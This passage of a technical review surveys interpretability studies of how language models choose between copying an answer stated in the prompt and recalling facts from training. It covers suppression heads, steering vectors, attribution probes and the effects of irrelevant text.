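The heads that favour the true answer might detect that a statement is false, or they might suppress copying in general. Campregher and colleagues tested this by making the first sentence true, as in "iPhone was developed by Apple". Heads that suppressed only falsehoods would not reduce accuracy here. But when they increased the heads' attention to the stated answer fivefold, GPT-2 gave the correct answer less than 90% of the time, and with a tenfold increase, less than 70%. Pythia's accuracy also fell below 70% with a tenfold increase, and it mostly produced "the" or "also" instead. The heads evidently suppress copying whether or not the statement is true, as McDougall and colleagues' description implies.

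They also work better on some subjects than on others. One head in Pythia favoured the false answer when the answer was a place and the true one when it was a language. Its average effect across all prompts was close to zero, so a search based on averages would have missed it.

#### A newer model

Dotsinski and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, which gave the true answer to 15% of the original prompts. They tried disabling the head that most favoured the false answer and boosting the two that most favoured the true one, but these changes raised true answers only to 22%. The choice may depend on many more heads in Llama, or the logit lens may have missed the important ones. Self-repair could also hide the effect of disabling a head. The finding that a couple of heads can reverse the outcome does not extend to this model, which is only slightly larger than Pythia 6.9B.

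### Steering between copying and recall

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, looked for a single direction that controls the choice. They took facts covering 27 relations, such as a person's place of death or a landmark's continent, and wrote two sentences around a false answer to each. For a question about Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, the relevant sentence placed the ridge in the Americas. The irrelevant one described the Americas as a popular source of heirloom seeds. At layer $\ell$, the team averaged the activations at the false answer's tokens over each set of sentences and subtracted one average from the other:

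$$v_\ell=\mu_\ell^{\text{irrelevant}}-\mu_\ell^{\text{relevant}}.$$

The arbitration vector $v_\ell$ is added to the activations with strength $\alpha$. A positive $\alpha$ should make a model treat the text as irrelevant and answer from memory, and a negative $\alpha$ should make it copy its answer from the text.

They tested this on Gemma 2 2B, OLMo 2 1B and T5Gemma 2B, which has a separate encoder that processes the prompt. The questions came from two public collections, PopQA and EntityQuestions. To test recall, they used prompts that stated a false answer with authority ("According to records, ..."). Without steering, the models gave almost no true answers to these prompts. To test copying, they used prompts that only mentioned the false answer in passing ("Official logs include the Dublin entry."). The table gives the highest exact-match scores at any layer, with $\alpha=30$ for recall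 and $\alpha=-3$ for copying.

| Model and order of the prompt | Recall restored: PopQA | Recall restored: EntityQuestions | Copying induced: PopQA | Copying induced: EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, question first | 66% | 53% | 34% | 38% |
| T5Gemma 2B, question first | 74% | 74% | 46% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 1B, question first | 25% | 36% | 15% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 2B, context first | 54% | 43% | 3% | 3% |
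| T5Gemma 2B, context first | 70% | 68% | 21% | 31% |
| OLMo 2 1B, context first | 52% | 54% | 8% | 10% |

These numbers come from the paper's figure captions. For prompts with the question first, the main text gives 42% for Gemma's recall on EntityQuestions, where the caption gives 53%, and 54% for T5Gemma's copying on PopQA, where the caption gives 46%.

Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall. Inducing recall took ten times the steering strength and made the output much less fluent. It also worked only when they steered at the false answer's tokens. Steering at the subject or the last token reduced copying without bringing back the true answer. They could induce copying from any of the three positions with little loss of fluency.

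But in every row of the table, steering restored recall more often than it induced copying, so copying can be "easier" only in the sense that it takes a smaller push. The two tests also differ in difficulty. In the recall test, the model has to return to the answer it would give without the false statement. In the copying test, it has to answer with a word from a sentence that doesn't address the question. The instructions may have mattered too, because they told the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there and otherwise to use their own knowledge.

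It is also unclear whether the vector represents a choice between sources. After steering towards recall, Gemma's attention in later layers fell for the false answer and rose for the subject, as expected if it had returned to parametric recall. However, when the context comes first, a decoder-only model such as Gemma processes the false answer before the question, so its activations at the false answer cannot contain a decision about that question. A simpler explanation is that adding a large vector to these activations makes it hard for later heads to use them, much like deleting the word. Comparing the vector with a random one of the same length would help distinguish the two explanations.

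### Reading the source from activations

When the prompt and the model's memory conflict, the answer shows which one the model used, but otherwise researchers need another way to tell. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained probes to identify the source of answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Using Wikipedia passages, they first tested whether the model could name a person, place or other entity from the passage without seeing it. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If it could not, they left the name in, so the model had to read it. The model then completed a sentence that called for the name.

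A linear probe that combined information from all layers reached an F1 score of 0.91 to 0.92 at the first generated token. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording could account for some of the probe's performance but not most of it. The probe also labelled at least 92% of cases correctly on two public question sets, one where a supplied paragraph contained the answer and one with no supporting text.

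In the training data, though, a name that the model had to read was always in the passage, and a name that it had to recall never was. A probe could score well just by detecting whether the answer was in the prompt. Brink and colleagues ran three tests of such shortcuts:

- **A decoy.** They placed the correct answer in an unrelated context, so the model had no reason to read it from there. The linear probe's score fell to 0.724. A small neural network, which had done slightly better than the linear probe on the original data, fell to 0.541, close to chance.
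- **An irrelevant passage.** When they paired a fact that the model knew with an unrelated passage, the probe attributed 92% of answers to memory. It was therefore not simply detecting that the prompt contained a passage.
- **Two sources.** When the model knew the answer and the passage also contained it, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage, so it was not simply detecting that the model knew the fact.

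The decoy result suggests that the linear probe relies partly on the answer's presence in the prompt. This weakens the third test, since a probe using this shortcut would also indicate that models prefer the passage when they have both sources. The 87.1% figure comes from the probe's own classifications, and the test includes no independent check of which source the model used. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026), which compares activations on passages inside and outside a model's training data, recommends two safeguards: prompts that force the model to use one source, and interventions such as activation patching. Brink and colleagues' training data provides the first safeguard, but a probe alone cannot provide the second.

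*Context or Knowledge* (2026) edited selected keys and values that the model had stored while reading. This changed whether the answer came from the document or from memory, even when the instructions favoured the other source. The paper treats the model's own report of its source as a separate question. For instance, a model with no record of how it produced an answer might still attribute it to the document only because the answer doesn't match its memory.

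### When the model already knows what the prompt states

Attribution scores have a similar problem, because a passage may score close to zero if it repeats what the model learned in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measured this for ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other methods. They further trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B on a collection of cybersecurity documents. Each of their 1,987 test questions came with six passages, three from those documents and three from documents left out of the training.

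After the extra training, scores fell for the three methods that score a passage by its effect on the response's probability, including ContextCite and AttriBoT. The order of the passages also changed. The rankings before and after training agreed at only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most. Some of this change may be unrelated to the new knowledge, because further training alters a model in other ways. Training another copy of the model on unrelated documents would show how much of the change is unrelated.

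Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model had trained on. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores were about as uninformative at every threshold, so a poorly chosen cut-off does not by itself explain the result.

Attribution scores have been called unfaithful because they can make a passage that supports the answer appear irrelevant. This criticism is right if the scores are meant to measure support, but a low score may be correct as a measure of cause, because the model would have given the same answer without the passage. Removing the passage leaves another copy of the information, as it would if a sentence appeared twice in the prompt, but this copy is in the model's weights, and researchers have no simple way to delete it. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the model ignored the passage or used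 it without needing it.

### Irrelevant text that weakens recall

A prompt can interfere with recall even when it offers no competing answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use the prompt "The capital of Germany is" as an example. Putting "Computers are useful." before it lowered the logit for "Berlin" by 1.1. A longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3, almost as much as the 2.6 drop from the false statement that the capital is Munich. The paper studied the effect in base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-2 XL.

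Irrelevant text left the first step of parametric recall, in which MLPs enrich the subject, essentially unchanged. With or without that text, the MLPs at the subject in all five models added information that favoured words associated with that subject over words associated with another one. The test excluded the answer itself, so a hint in the subject's name could not have produced the result. This is better evidence of enrichment than the GPT-2 prompts about products whose names include the maker's. But the MLPs also enriched the irrelevant words, so "Computers" acquired associations of its own.

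#### Copying without a matching cue

When "Computers are useful" comes before "The capital of Germany is", an induction head has no matching cue at the last position, yet some heads still carried words from the first sentence there. To test whether these copying heads need a cue, Kukreja and colleagues used sequences of the form A B ... A, in which an induction head would promote B. They then replaced the first A with another token, which removed the cue but left B in place. The copying heads kept 7–26% of their direct effect on the score of B, while ordinary induction heads kept at most 4%.

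The team calls the remaining effect parroting. It shows that models can copy without the match that defines induction. The same head can do both, though most of the effect of these heads did depend on the cue. The comparison slightly favours the copying heads, because the team had selected them for how well they copied from irrelevant text.

#### Why "Berlin" loses support

Words copied from the irrelevant text could take probability away from "Berlin", but that would not explain why its logit falls. Blocking eight copying heads from reading the irrelevant text changed the correct answer's logit by no more than about 0.1 in any model.

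Kukreja and colleagues therefore looked for heads that attended to the irrelevant text and also gave the correct answer less direct support when it was present. They call these intrusion heads, and they split what each one writes at the last position into two parts:

$$o_h=P_h+U_h.$$

$P_h$ comes from the irrelevant text and $U_h$ from everything else, mostly the question. $P_h$ raised the scores of words such as "Computers" but had almost no direct effect on the correct answer. The loss came from $U_h$, which now supported the answer less. The information about Germany was still at the subject, but less of it reached the end of the prompt.

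The team then blocked about ten of these heads in each model from reading the irrelevant text. If a head had given a share $a_h$ of its attention to that text, softmax passes this share on to the remaining positions, and the head's output changes by

$$-P_h+\frac{a_h}{1-a_h}\,U_h.$$

A head that gave half its attention to the irrelevant text would lose $P_h$, and its $U_h$ would double. The team chose the heads once, using simple factual questions, then applied the same block to four other tasks in four of the models. These included school maths problems with irrelevant sentences added and medical questions with unrelated abstracts. On average, the block recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text and largely preserved the benefit of useful text. It affected only about 1% of each model's heads, but someone had to specify which text to block.

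Heads outside this group also matter. Kukreja and colleagues took all the heads in the middle third of each network and replaced their output at the last position with their output from a run without the irrelevant text. In four of the models, this restored 41–90% of the logit that the correct answer had lost. In Qwen2.5 7B, it restored nothing when the irrelevant text was a long paragraph, and shorter irrelevant text had raised the answer's logit, so there was no loss to restore. Stopping these heads from attending to the irrelevant text recovered very little. Most of the damage in the middle layers therefore seems to reach these heads indirectly, through activations that the text had already changed.

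### Is copying the default?

When a prompt contains one direct answer to a question, most models use it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that four of the five models tested followed a single source in the prompt 94–100% of the time, and that their confidence in the answer learned in training made little difference. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which, in over 60% of cases, irrelevant text led six models to stop giving an answer they had learned in training. This doesn't show that the models copied from the prompt, because a model can fail to recall a fact without copying anything.

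A model is often right to follow the prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, mention that Argentina's men were football world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that match needs the prompt to correct it. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", and on similar prompts about athletes' sports, authors, companies and official languages. On average, the models gave the true answer from memory 24% of the time.

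Larger models answered from memory more often. The rank correlation between model size and the share of answers from memory was 0.53 overall, and between 0.43 and 0.81 for individual types of fact. But some small models had not learned the facts. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models, for example, could not name the author of a single book in the test. The correlations were weakest for capitals and official languages, which nearly all models except the smallest could name. Part of the trend probably reflects larger models having learned more facts, and not a stronger tendency to answer from memory among models that have learned the same facts.

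Size is also only one influence among several:

- **Further training.** Training after the base stage lowered the use of memory by an average of 13 percentage points in the Qwen3 family. In Mistral's Ministral 3 family, it raised the use of memory by 21 points in the ordinary chat versions and lowered it by 5 in the reasoning versions.
- **Wording.** Changing only the wording of the question shifted the share of answers from memory by up to 95 points. In Qwen3-14B, for example, it made a very large difference whether the prompt asked a direct question or began a sentence with "Of course, the capital of".
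- **Surrounding text.** A fluent passage in support of the false answer increased copying in all 31 models. Placing about 128 tokens on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised copying in Pythia 2.8B from 29% to 93%, but in some Qwen3 and Ministral models the same filler reduced it by tens of points.

Models thus often copy from the prompt when it directly answers the question, but copying is not a fixed tendency of a given model. Farahani and colleagues' models mostly copied a false answer when the prompt stated it as fact and ignored one mentioned in passing. This suggests that the models do not copy just any plausible word, and that some filtering for relevance comes before the copying.

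It is unclear how the largest current models make this choice. In the models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, the logit lens revealed a preference for one answer only in the second half of the network, but it does not show which components produced that preference. Studies that changed individual heads or steered the choice used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B had no clear counterpart to the few decisive heads found in GPT-2. Farahani and colleagues suggest that the control they found may emerge with scale, because it was weaker in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo than in the two models with 2 billion. But OLMo also comes from a different family, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size. A better test would apply the same intervention to models of several sizes from one family, using only facts that all of them can recall.
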